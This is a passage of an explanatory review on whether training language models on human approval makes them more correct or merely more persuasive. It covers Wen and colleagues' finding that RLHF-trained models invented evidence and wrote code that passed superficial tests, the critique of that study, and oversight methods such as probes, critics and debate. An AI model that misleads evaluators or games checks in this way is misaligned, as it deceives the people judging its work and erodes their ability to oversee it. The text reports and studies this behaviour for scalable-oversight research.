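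The human evaluators took no part in this training. Wen and colleagues hired 45 readers through the freelancing site Upwork, gave each a trial of ten arguments, and kept 35. They dropped people with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. They also recruited 20 students with Python experience and kept ten, after removing some who were careless and some who appeared to submit ChatGPT's verdicts as their own. The readers had the full passage and three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes per question and could run the program on tests they wrote. No evaluator knew whether an output came from the model before or after training, and none judged the same question twice.

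Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one. Programmers earned $9 for a correct verdict and $1 for an incorrect one at full confidence, $4 and $2 at 75% confidence, and $2 for "unsure". A programmer who thought a program equally likely to be right or wrong could therefore expect $5 from choosing full confidence, $3 from choosing 75% and $2 from choosing "unsure". Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against reading the confidence ratings as probabilities. In their analysis, they counted "unsure" as not approving the output.

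### Approval rose mainly for wrong answers

Evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions in each of three settings. After training, the share of correct outputs barely changed, but approval rose in all three.

| Reward signal | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
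| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training with the task-specific reward model, the readers were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

The table also makes it possible to work out where the extra approval went. An evaluator errs either by approving a wrong output or by failing to approve a correct one. If the share of correct outputs stays constant, then

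change in wrong outputs approved = (change in approval + change in error) / 2

change in correct outputs approved = (change in approval − change in error) / 2

With the general reward model, evaluators approved about 8 more wrong answers per 100 outputs and only 1 more correct answer. In programming, they approved about 14 more wrong programs and no more correct ones. With the task-specific reward model, they approved about 11 more wrong answers and about 5 fewer correct ones. If correctness rose, each percentage point of the increase would shift these figures by half a point. These results don't fit a general increase in polish, which would have raised approval of right and wrong answers alike.

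Error rates rose for most evaluators in all three settings (71% with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming). The programming group had only ten people, though, and its result was just within the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049). Evaluators put in at least as much effort when judging the trained model. Readers used their full three minutes before and after the model's training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

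The false positive rates are based on fewer questions than the other columns. Wen and colleagues drew 200 of the 250 questions from those where both versions of the model were right or both were wrong, in about equal numbers, so only roughly 100 questions per setting could count toward these rates. If each question received one verdict, the margin of error on each increase is about 15 points either way. It is fairly certain that the rate rose in all three settings, but the size of each increase is uncertain.

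To help identify the cause, Wen and colleagues trained the models again with a reward for being correct, as judged by the answer key or the full set of tests, and had people evaluate answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness improved this time, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than before. On the reading questions, the model got better at choosing answers but no better at arguing for them, and many evaluators answered "unsure". The flaws in the original reward therefore mattered, and reinforcement learning does not by itself make wrong answers more persuasive.

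### How the wrong answers persuaded people

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version did so more convincingly. One question asked what would follow from redirecting funds to open-access journals. Both versions wrongly chose the option that publishers would gain funds. The original version argued in general terms about subscriptions and fees, while the trained version invented evidence full of economic statistics. An evaluator approved the trained version's answer because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

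Other wrong answers became more coherent. The starting model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which made the error easier to notice. The trained model defended the same option throughout. It also quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong option, so even an evaluator who looked up the quotation would find it there. Its fallacies were usually harder to spot. After training, readers more often approved wrong answers with full confidence, while programmers more often approved them with 75% confidence.

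In programming, the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the evaluator's tests, usually three to five. In one problem, the program had to determine whether a cinema clerk could give every customer change. The starting model's program looked up the two previous people in the queue even when there were none, and an evaluator spotted the mistake in the code. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it had no such obvious mistake and passed five of the evaluator's tests.

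The trained model's programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions, which divide a program into named parts, and more complicated branching. Evaluators who could not follow the logic had to rely on their own simple tests, which were much like the tests used to set the reward in training.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the errors with a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity as input. Similar probes had scored 99.3%, on a scale where guessing gives 50%, when tested on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. On the approval-trained model, the probe did little better than guessing. A method that detects deliberately planted misbehaviour may therefore miss errors that became convincing as a side effect of training.

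### Could training have removed only the visible errors?

Wen and colleagues guarded against the selection effect in the worked example by leaving out questions that either version of the model got right. Each reading question had only two options, so on the remaining questions both versions must have chosen the same wrong option and differed only in their arguments for it. The rises of 23 to 24 points therefore measure how much more often people accepted the same false conclusion when the trained model argued for it.

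Training could make wrong answers more convincing without teaching the model a new way to mislead evaluators. Some of the model's arguments contradicted themselves before training, and training may have removed the contradictions. Evaluators had recognized wrong answers by these contradictions, so removing them would improve the prose but make the errors harder to notice.

Programs are less clear-cut because a wrong program can contain several faults. Suppose a program crashes on an empty list and also gives wrong results for very large numbers. If training fixes only the crash, the program still counts as wrong, but evaluators are more likely to approve it. The false positive rate then rises even though the program has improved. A reward for passing the two easiest tests would encourage this kind of partial repair.

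In two of the published examples, the trained model's program passed more of the full set of tests than the starting model's (26.8% vs. 0%, and 44.7% vs. 34.2%). In two others it passed fewer (26.8% vs. 58.3%, and 32.6% vs. 58.1%) and still fooled the evaluator, so those two cannot be explained as partial repairs. Comparing the average share of tests that wrong programs passed before and after training would show which pattern is more common.

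The questions that both versions got wrong are also probably harder than average. Comparing the two versions on the same questions controls for that difficulty, but the absolute rates, such as 70.2%, may not apply to a model's errors in general.

### The critique: a model that could not read the story

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll had planned to build on this experiment by replacing human feedback with AI feedback. When they reran the original code for the general reading setting, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The fine-tuned model that the original researchers had released already answered B in 88.5% of cases before any reinforcement learning.

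Chandna, Fluri and Carroll concluded that the cause was missing text. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in the 2026 blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR, they report that the training code cut each story to fit a limit of 482 tokens, although Llama 2 could have taken in up to 4,096. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions of each story, and it judged that the shortened version lacked the information needed to determine the answer for about 86 to 88% of the questions. GPT-4o can misjudge this, but it answered more than 90% of the questions correctly when it had the full story.

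The reward model was not given the story. It scored each answer from the question, the two options and the argument, so it could learn what a good argument sounds like but could not check quotations or penalise invented ones. The task-specific reward model also lacked the story when it was trained on human verdicts. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions these choices. This is not quite right about the reward model, because a table in the paper's appendix lists its inputs, which do not include the story. But the paper does not discuss the omission, and a reader of the main text would probably assume that the reward model had the story, as the human evaluators did.

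Because of these two gaps, the language model usually could not find the right answer and the reward model could not have identified it, which left the language model little to learn except persuasion. Under those conditions, a model that always chooses B and argues well is close to the best that training can produce. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. But they object to calling this experiment a standard case of RLHF with paid evaluators, and they think it greatly exaggerates the size of the effect.

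The critics found milder faults in the programming experiment. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. That limit could encourage dense code with few helper functions, so it may account for some of the loss of readability that Wen and colleagues attributed to the reward. But the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the programming result.

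### What the rerun changed

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the general reading experiment and trained again. They gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model. To handle the longer texts, they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion parameters. They also had the model reason before choosing an option, instead of choosing first and then justifying its choice as in the original experiment.

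With the story available, training with the same kind of reward raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, training had made the model more persuasive, but its accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

To find out how much of the gain came from the full story, they ran an ablation that kept the new model and new prompts but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing, so access to the story accounts for most of the gain.

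The ablation fits less well with their conclusion that the missing text entirely explains the reward hacking. They define reward hacking as a rising reward combined with falling accuracy, and the ablation showed none even though the text was still missing. Either the newer model or the new prompts must have stopped accuracy from falling, but they did not test the two separately. They reply that either explanation would show how fragile the original result was. Their definition is also narrower than the original claim. It excludes a model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays at 50%, although Wen and colleagues' main finding was that approval rose without a matching rise in correctness.

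The new prompts also described a checker that marks whether each quotation matches the story, and they told the reward model not to trust quotations that don't. Inventing quotations had been one of the main ways the original model made its answers persuasive. The repaired experiment therefore gave the reward model not only the story but also an aid that ordinary evaluators often lack.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat all of the original work. They did not retrain with the task-specific reward model, although they see no reason why it would avoid the same problem. They examined the programming code but did not rerun the training. Each reading run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, and their budget allowed only one run at a time.

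They also did not repeat the human study, so nobody measured whether people found the remaining wrong answers more convincing than before. Suppose evaluators initially approved 46.7% of wrong answers, the original rate before training in this setting. At 49% accuracy, they would approve about 24 wrong answers in every 100 answers. At 72% accuracy, only 28 in every 100 are wrong, so they would have to approve 85% of those to reach the same number. The repaired training could therefore have made the remaining errors considerably more persuasive and still have left people with fewer false beliefs.

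### The reply, and what survives

Wen and colleagues replied in a section of the critique's December 1, 2025 version on the forum LessWrong. They said they withheld the passage from the reward model deliberately, to imitate realistic supervision, because people with limited time cannot check a long article for every answer. Earlier research on AI debate had also used judges who could not read the whole text. They defended shortening the stories on the grounds that popular training software commonly cuts inputs, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts, even if the leading laboratories may be able to.

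They also dispute that they deliberately trained a deceptive model. They did not instruct the model to deceive, show it examples of deception or explicitly reward deception. They describe the work as a "model organism" study, which creates a problem under controlled conditions to examine it, and the flawed reward was part of that design. They grant that intention is a matter of degree and that people may draw the line differently.

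The defence for withholding the passage from the reward model is only partly convincing. In the earlier debate research, judges who lacked the text had help, such as an opposing debater or verified quotations. The evaluators in the human study had three minutes, which is far too short to read 5,000 tokens but long enough to look up a quotation. The reward model that was supposed to represent people like them had no text in which to look one up.

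Calling the experiment a model organism also changes which conclusions it can support. The 2024 paper distinguished its work from studies that use rewards "designed to be hacked" and described its subject as what emerges from "standard, innocuous practices". A controlled demonstration with a flawed reward shows that an effect can occur, but it is a poor guide to how often or how strongly the effect occurs elsewhere.

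The critics questioned how the models had been trained, but not the finding that people approved more wrong answers. The reading model learned to satisfy a judge that had no access to the evidence, and its arguments then also misled people who had the evidence but little time. This agrees with theoretical work by Lang and colleagues, in which training rewards plausibility when evaluators see only part of what happened and cannot check the facts.

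The size of the effect in ordinary training remains unsettled. The dispute suggests that it depends on whether the evaluator can tell right from wrong and whether the model can get the answer right. The original reading experiment met neither condition, and the repaired one met both far better. Missing text is now easier to avoid, since Llama 3.1 can process 128,000 tokens at once. But a longer input limit does not give human evaluators more time, and on some tasks even a capable model may produce a convincing answer more easily than a correct one.

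The programming result withstands the critique better. Its reward at least depended on whether programs worked, most problem descriptions were complete, and no one has shown that repairing the code would reverse the outcome. However, the model was trained on two easy tests chosen to resemble human approval, not on human approval itself. The result therefore shows that training a model to pass superficial checks can produce programs that pass other superficial checks, but it is less direct evidence about reward models trained on people's choices.

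### Later evidence on ratings and explanations

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also compared a model before and after RLHF, but measured misleading language instead of wrong verdicts. Training raised the share of responses with the top rating of five to more than 80%, an increase of 48%. On marketplace tasks, four kinds of misleading language also became considerably more common: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims, and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression). Ratings and misleading language rose together, as we would expect if approval rewards apparent correctness. But vague or unverified claims can be true, and the measure does not show how many false claims evaluators came to believe.

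*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) isolated the influence of explanations, without any training. It assigned 25 people to each of several types of explanation and paid them in a way that rewarded judging the AI's answers correctly. It measured "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, which is different from the false positive rate. False trust was very high when the explanation only supported the answer, and lowest when it gave both the merits and the drawbacks.

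The reading model in Wen and colleagues' experiment had to choose an option and defend it, so its explanations were one-sided. This format may account for some of the persuasion, including why the false positive rate was already above 40% before training. It cannot explain the rise during training, because the model argued for a single option both before and after. This suggests that the same training could do less harm where the model must also give the case against its answer.

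## Experiments in which training on human judgments reduced errors

In Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's repaired experiment, training on predicted human approval raised a model's accuracy from 49% to 72%. Earlier experiments also found fewer errors after training on human judgments. In most of them, evaluators could check outputs against a reference, such as the text being summarised, a worked solution or the correct final answer. In experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation, by contrast, a model sometimes avoids errors that its teacher made.

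### Summaries and instructions

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. Hired evaluators read each post and chose the better of two summaries. A reward model trained on about 65,000 of these choices then guided reinforcement learning. Evaluators preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those written by the people who wrote the posts 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Approval training also made the summaries longer, but a 6.7-billion-parameter version still won about 65% of comparisons after correcting for length.

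Evaluators can prefer a summary that is wrong, so Stiennon and colleagues also had them rate accuracy, meaning how well the post supported the summary's statements. The approval-trained models scored higher on accuracy than the imitation-trained ones, although they improved most in how much of the post they covered. Anyone with both texts could detect the errors that disappeared by comparing the two. The reward model learned part of this skill. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model preferred the original 97% of the time. It was worse at recognising improvements that shortened a summary, preferring them 63% of the time compared with 76% for people.

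These results required close supervision of the evaluators. In an earlier project on summaries, evaluators had given high marks to outputs that the researchers considered poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their evaluators, answered questions in a chat room and monitored the evaluators' agreement with the researchers, which reached 77%. Even so, heavy optimisation against an early reward model eventually made the summaries worse.

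Evaluators may also approve an error that they could have caught. In one example, which the researchers picked to illustrate a difficult trade-off, seven evaluators compared two summaries of a post by a bride-to-be who wrote that she was anxious about shopping for a dress. The first summary inaccurately described her as doubting whether to try on dresses at all. The second was accurate but missed the gist of the post. Four of the evaluators chose the first.

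InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to general requests. As described earlier, it invented information less often, again on tasks where evaluators could compare the answer with a source text. Ouyang and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people and models are prone to answer with common misconceptions. In summary, they report that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in their detailed discussion they call the gains small, though statistically significant. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

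Later research supports the claim that approval training removes well-known falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that RLHF, training on AI feedback and direct training on preferences all reduce invented claims, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Evaluators can look up errors of this kind, but obscure facts are harder to check. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and received three different answers, all plausible but wrong.

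### Marking each step of the reasoning

Outcome supervision provides feedback only on the final result, so the learner has to work out which part of the solution was wrong. In process supervision, evaluators judge each step.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers, using grade-school arithmetic problems. Evaluators saw the problem, a correct worked solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step that contained an incorrect statement or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Their marks on 1,560 solutions gave 9,856 labelled steps, which the researchers used to train a reward model. During training, the language model wrote 96 candidates for each step, continued from the one the reward model scored highest, and then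 learned to imitate the resulting solutions.

Other versions were trained with a checkable reward. They generated 96 full solutions and were trained to imitate only those whose final number matched the answer key. This can reinforce bad reasoning, because a solution with a wrong step can still reach the right answer. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model had to work out how many masks he uses in two days. It correctly found that he uses six masks a day. It then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", but still multiplied six by two and got the right answer, 12.

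Uesato and colleagues measured two error rates. The final-answer error is the share of problems for which the model gave a wrong final number. The reasoning error is the share of correctly answered problems for which evaluators found at least one wrong step in the solution.

| Training | How the answer was chosen | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
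| Imitating human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then answer key | Most common answer | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Imitation, then reward model trained on step labels | Reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Imitation, then reward model trained on final answers | Reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |

The drop from 19.8% to 3.8% overstates what the step labels contributed, because the better model had also imitated human solutions and used a reward model to select its answers. The measurements of reasoning errors are also noisy. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if it counted only errors that both raters noticed, and 31.7% if it counted errors that either rater noticed. The 3.8% figure would be 0.5% or 7.1%, respectively.

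A fairer comparison of judged and checkable rewards uses models that all started by imitating human solutions and all gave their most common answer. Final-answer error was 20.2% after training on the answer key and 17.6% after training on the step-level reward model, so the judged reward did slightly better even when measured against the answer key. However, the step-level reward model reflected more than human judgment, because the researchers had so few human labels that they built it on top of a reward model that had already learned from final answers.

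A reward model trained only on final answers worked about as well. Its ratings of individual steps matched the human labels 85% of the time, but the labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognising a sound step is easier to learn than calculating the answer. They warn that this may not carry over to other subjects. In arithmetic, a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong, whereas manipulating a user may raise the satisfaction the user reports.

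#### Harder problems and more labels

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected far more labels on harder mathematics. Their evaluators labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. In the main phase, which produced about 95% of the labels, evaluators stopped at the first wrong step. They were given the correct final answer but no worked solution. To qualify for the main phase, they had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time in a trial.

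The researchers mostly showed labellers solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. Only 13% of the solutions in the main phase reached the correct answer, yet 74% of the labelled steps were correct. Marking such a solution "wrong" as a whole gives little information about which steps to avoid.

The resulting reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. A ten-step solution with each step at 99% scores about 90%. If one step is at 20% instead, the score falls to about 18%.

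Lightman and colleagues tested the step-level reward model by having it choose the best of a model's solutions to each problem. Its choices were correct for 78.2% of 500 test problems. They also tested it on 234 questions from recent exams, which the model that wrote the solutions could not have seen in pre-training. Choosing among 100 solutions to each question, the step-level reward model picked a right answer for 72.9% of them, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

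Because those two reward models had learned from different solutions, the researchers ran a smaller comparison on identical ones, using the large step-level reward model in place of human evaluators. Training on step labels again worked best. Training on the large model's single overall verdict for each solution also worked better than training on the answer key. The researchers attributed this to the large model rejecting solutions that reached the right answer by wrong reasoning, while the answer key accepted them.

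In both projects, the evaluators had a worked solution or at least the correct final answer. The results therefore show how well step-by-step judgment works when errors are detectable, but leave open whether people could find the mistakes in a proof whose conclusion nobody had checked. Lightman and colleagues also used the reward model only to choose among solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so that model could not learn which errors the reward model missed.

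*VeriGate* (2026) cites evidence that models trained directly on step-level scores can exploit flaws in the scoring without reasoning better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) attributes this to step-level reward models still being learned judges, and proposes replacing them with programmed checks of each step. Other researchers have trained step-level judges with formal verification tools instead of human labels. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), existing step-level reward models typically fail to generalise to mathematics harder than the standard datasets, and do worse than language models prompted to criticise each step.

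Outside mathematics, it is less clear what makes a step correct. *PRO-Step* (2026) applies the method to systems that answer questions by retrieving documents, where a step must be both logically valid and supported by the retrieved text. For AI agents, the value of a single action often becomes clear only from what happens later.

### When a model outperforms its teacher

Human evaluators may one day have to judge work they can't fully understand. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied a small-scale version of this problem by training a strong model on labels from a weak one.

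They first trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, on which it made mistakes. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those faulty labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do. The measure of success is the share of the gap that the student closes:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

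If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and a copy of the student trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the copy. A student that perfectly imitated its teacher would also be right 60% of the time, so it would recover none of the gap.

When a model at about the level of GPT-2 taught GPT-4 on language tasks, the student typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. These experiments are the clearest evidence in this section that training can remove errors the evaluator cannot detect, because the student got right the kinds of example that the teacher had mislabelled. Burns and colleagues explain that a large pre-trained model has already learned much of what it needs for the task, so the labels only have to indicate which task to perform, and they can do this even if many are wrong.

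The student did much worse as a reward model for chatbot replies, usually recovering only about 10% of the gap. The "correct" labels in that task were human preferences, so even a student that recovered the whole gap would have learned to predict approval well, but not necessarily correctness.

#### When the student copies the mistakes

The student model is more likely to copy mistakes that it can easily predict. Burns and colleagues showed this by making sets of labels with the same error rate but different kinds of error. The student became much more accurate than its labels when the errors came from reversing labels at random, since random errors largely cancel. It barely improved on a teacher whose mistakes it could reproduce exactly. When the labels were wrong on the longest questions, the student quickly learned that pattern.

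In the most extreme test, every question included the teacher's verdict and asked the student what it thought. The student could then easily match the labels by repeating the verdict. The share of the gap it recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. A chatbot is in a similar position when a user states a belief before asking a question and later rates the reply.

Longer training can also make the student copy more of the teacher's errors. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell, even before it had seen all the data once. Stopping training at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on language tasks, but finding that moment requires the correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from a mathematical analysis that the student is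 limited mainly by the teacher's quality and by a training objective that rewards matching the teacher, and that too much training makes the student fit the teacher's errors.

One remedy is to reward the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher. This raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest teacher and the strongest student. The method depends on the student's predictions being more accurate than the teacher's labels, and on some datasets it helped little or made results worse.

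Burns and colleagues also tested whether training on correctly labeled easy examples improves performance on hard ones. Training would depend on this if people could judge only easy cases reliably. Models trained on easy chess puzzles improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did no better than without the training, and sometimes slightly worse. On language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well across the full range of difficulty.

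The experiments omit a central feature of approval training, the teacher's judgment of what the student produces. The student labelled examples or chose chess moves without such judgments, so it had no opportunity to discover outputs that would fool the teacher. Burns and colleagues point to two further differences. Human-written text in pre-training already contains good answers to these tasks, which may make the students' knowledge unusually easy to draw out. Human mistakes may also be easier for a future model to imitate than a small model's mistakes were for GPT-4.

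### Why accurate marking can still reward guessing

Even an evaluator that detects every error can reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues consider a marking scheme that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly would score 0.1 points on average by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know". Guessing has the higher average score whenever there is any chance of being right.

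Models often have occasion to guess because some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern they could learn. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pre-training. Later training could teach it to admit that it doesn't know, but right-or-wrong marking discourages this.

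OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate*, which has the same title as the paper, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The comparison shows how much the marking can hide about a model's errors. The last three columns of the table below show each model's total score per 100 questions when a wrong answer loses zero, one or three points.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
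|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |

By the usual measure, o4-mini is slightly better. It gave 51 more answers than the other model, with two more right and 49 more wrong. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model whose probability of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

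p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so a model expects to gain points by answering only when its confidence is above the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, the penalty is one point, and a model that is 60% sure expects to gain 0.2 points by answering. At 75%, the penalty is three points (the paper prints two, which does not fit its formula), and the same model expects to lose 0.6 points. At 90%, the penalty is nine points.

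The threshold has to appear in the question because a model otherwise has no information about how cautious its answers should be. Neither model in the table had been told of a penalty, which may help explain why both score below zero when one applies. When the threshold is stated, the best policy in every version of the test is to answer if confidence exceeds the threshold and abstain otherwise.

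Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades answers against a written rubric. Even under that rubric, an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts. Kalai and colleagues recommend changing the scoring of the established tests, because developers who compete on them would have little reason to care about a separate test of honesty. They did not train a model under the new scoring, so its effect on invented claims remains a prediction.

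Experiments on arithmetic suggest that abstaining could substantially reduce errors. When Uesato and colleagues let a model skip the 30% of problems on which its chosen solution got the lowest scores from the step-level reward model, the final-answer error on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

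## Experiments that help evaluators find errors

Much of the work people now give AI systems has no source text, worked solution or answer key to check it against. If approval fails mainly because evaluators miss errors, better ways of checking should make approval match correctness more closely. Researchers study this as scalable oversight, the problem of how to supervise systems that may be better at the task than their supervisors. Most of their experiments use a second model to point out faults in the first model's work.

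### Critiques written by models

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, fine-tuned a language model to find flaws in summaries. Evaluators had the source passage and listed every flaw they could find, either unaided or with up to eight of the model's critiques. Those who saw the critiques listed about 50% more flaws. They found fault with 78% of the model-written summaries and rated them 4.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 54% and 5.6 for unaided evaluators.

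A longer list of flaws could mean that evaluators accepted bad suggestions. To test this, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and later asked the same writers to look for it in the evaluators' lists. Evaluators found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without them. The writers judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones. The model's critiques therefore helped evaluators find more real flaws with little loss of accuracy, though evaluators still missed more than half of the planted ones.

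McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model that critiques code. This training can also reward apparent correctness, because people who rate critiques may approve a convincing report of a bug that does not exist. The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The same contractors then rated critiques of that code, so they already knew of at least one error that a good critique should mention. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse.

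CriticGPT caught far more inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code unaided, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. But it also made petty complaints and reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

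reward model's score + c × number of passages criticised

A higher c makes critiques more thorough but produces more false alarms. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique, and could delete or add comments, were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone. They invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT but more than contractors working without it. The researchers do not know which balance between thoroughness and false alarms would produce the best training data. To find out, they would have to repeat data collection and training for each value of c, which they considered too expensive.

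An evaluator approves wrong code if a bug goes unnoticed and may reject correct code if a critic invents one. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics could also give evaluators new shared biases, which a reward model would then learn.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of it not code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor who read the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. A second contractor who rated "flawless" answers without a critique did so in only 6% of cases. This suggests that evaluators had approved many answers with errors they could have recognised. But the two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, and some contractors may have believed a false report. The researchers also did not test whether a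 model trained on the improved ratings would write better code.

### Debate and hidden evidence

Evaluators also need a way to tell when a critique is wrong. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models defend opposing answers and a weaker judge chooses between them. The proposal depends on false answers being harder to defend than to expose.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on QuALITY, the reading-comprehension dataset that Wen and colleagues also used. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. When debaters quoted from the story, a program marked the quotations that matched the text as verified. The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an assigned answer and the judge can ask it questions. The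 assigned answer was wrong half the time. Human judges chose the right answer 60% of the time without help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. For AI judges, the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%.

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive through best-of-N selection, keeping the arguments that another model rated most convincing. AI judges became less accurate when consultants were more persuasive, but more accurate when debaters were. As in Wen and colleagues' experiment, selecting for approval made a lone adviser more misleading, but it made two opponents more informative. The researchers only selected among arguments, so the result does not show what training debaters to win would do.

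Much of the gain probably arises because the judge cannot read the story. When human judges chose wrongly after a consultancy, it was most often because they had not got the consultant to reveal the key quotations. In a debate, the opponent has an incentive to supply them. The quotation check also matters because without it, Khan and colleagues point out, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge would have no way of knowing.

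In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks with AI judges. Debate beat consultancy on all types of task, but this is a weak test because the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. When the debaters had an article that the judge lacked, debate made every judge except the weakest more accurate than it was without help, but judges given the article did better still. On questions where judges had the same information as the debaters, such as mathematics and logic problems, debate helped a little or not at all. Gemini 1.5 Pro was less accurate when it judged debates between copies of itself than when it answered directly.

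Kenton and colleagues also examined cases in which the consultant, or one of the debaters, chose which answer to argue for. This is closer to how people ordinarily use a chatbot. Consultants that chose a wrong answer usually persuaded the judge. In a debate, judges rejected many more of the wrong choices but also more of the right ones. The stronger model chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task, so rejecting right choices had a large effect on accuracy. On the tasks with a hidden article, judges were more accurate overall with the consultant, so rejecting more wrong answers does not guarantee better judgments.

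### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied judges that could see the whole problem. In their version of debate, a strong model acts as both proposer and critic. The proposer writes an answer and argues for it, and the critic decides whether it agrees and explains why. Neither has to defend a position it considers wrong. After a second round of arguments, a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. For comparison, the researchers removed the critic and left only the proposer's defence.

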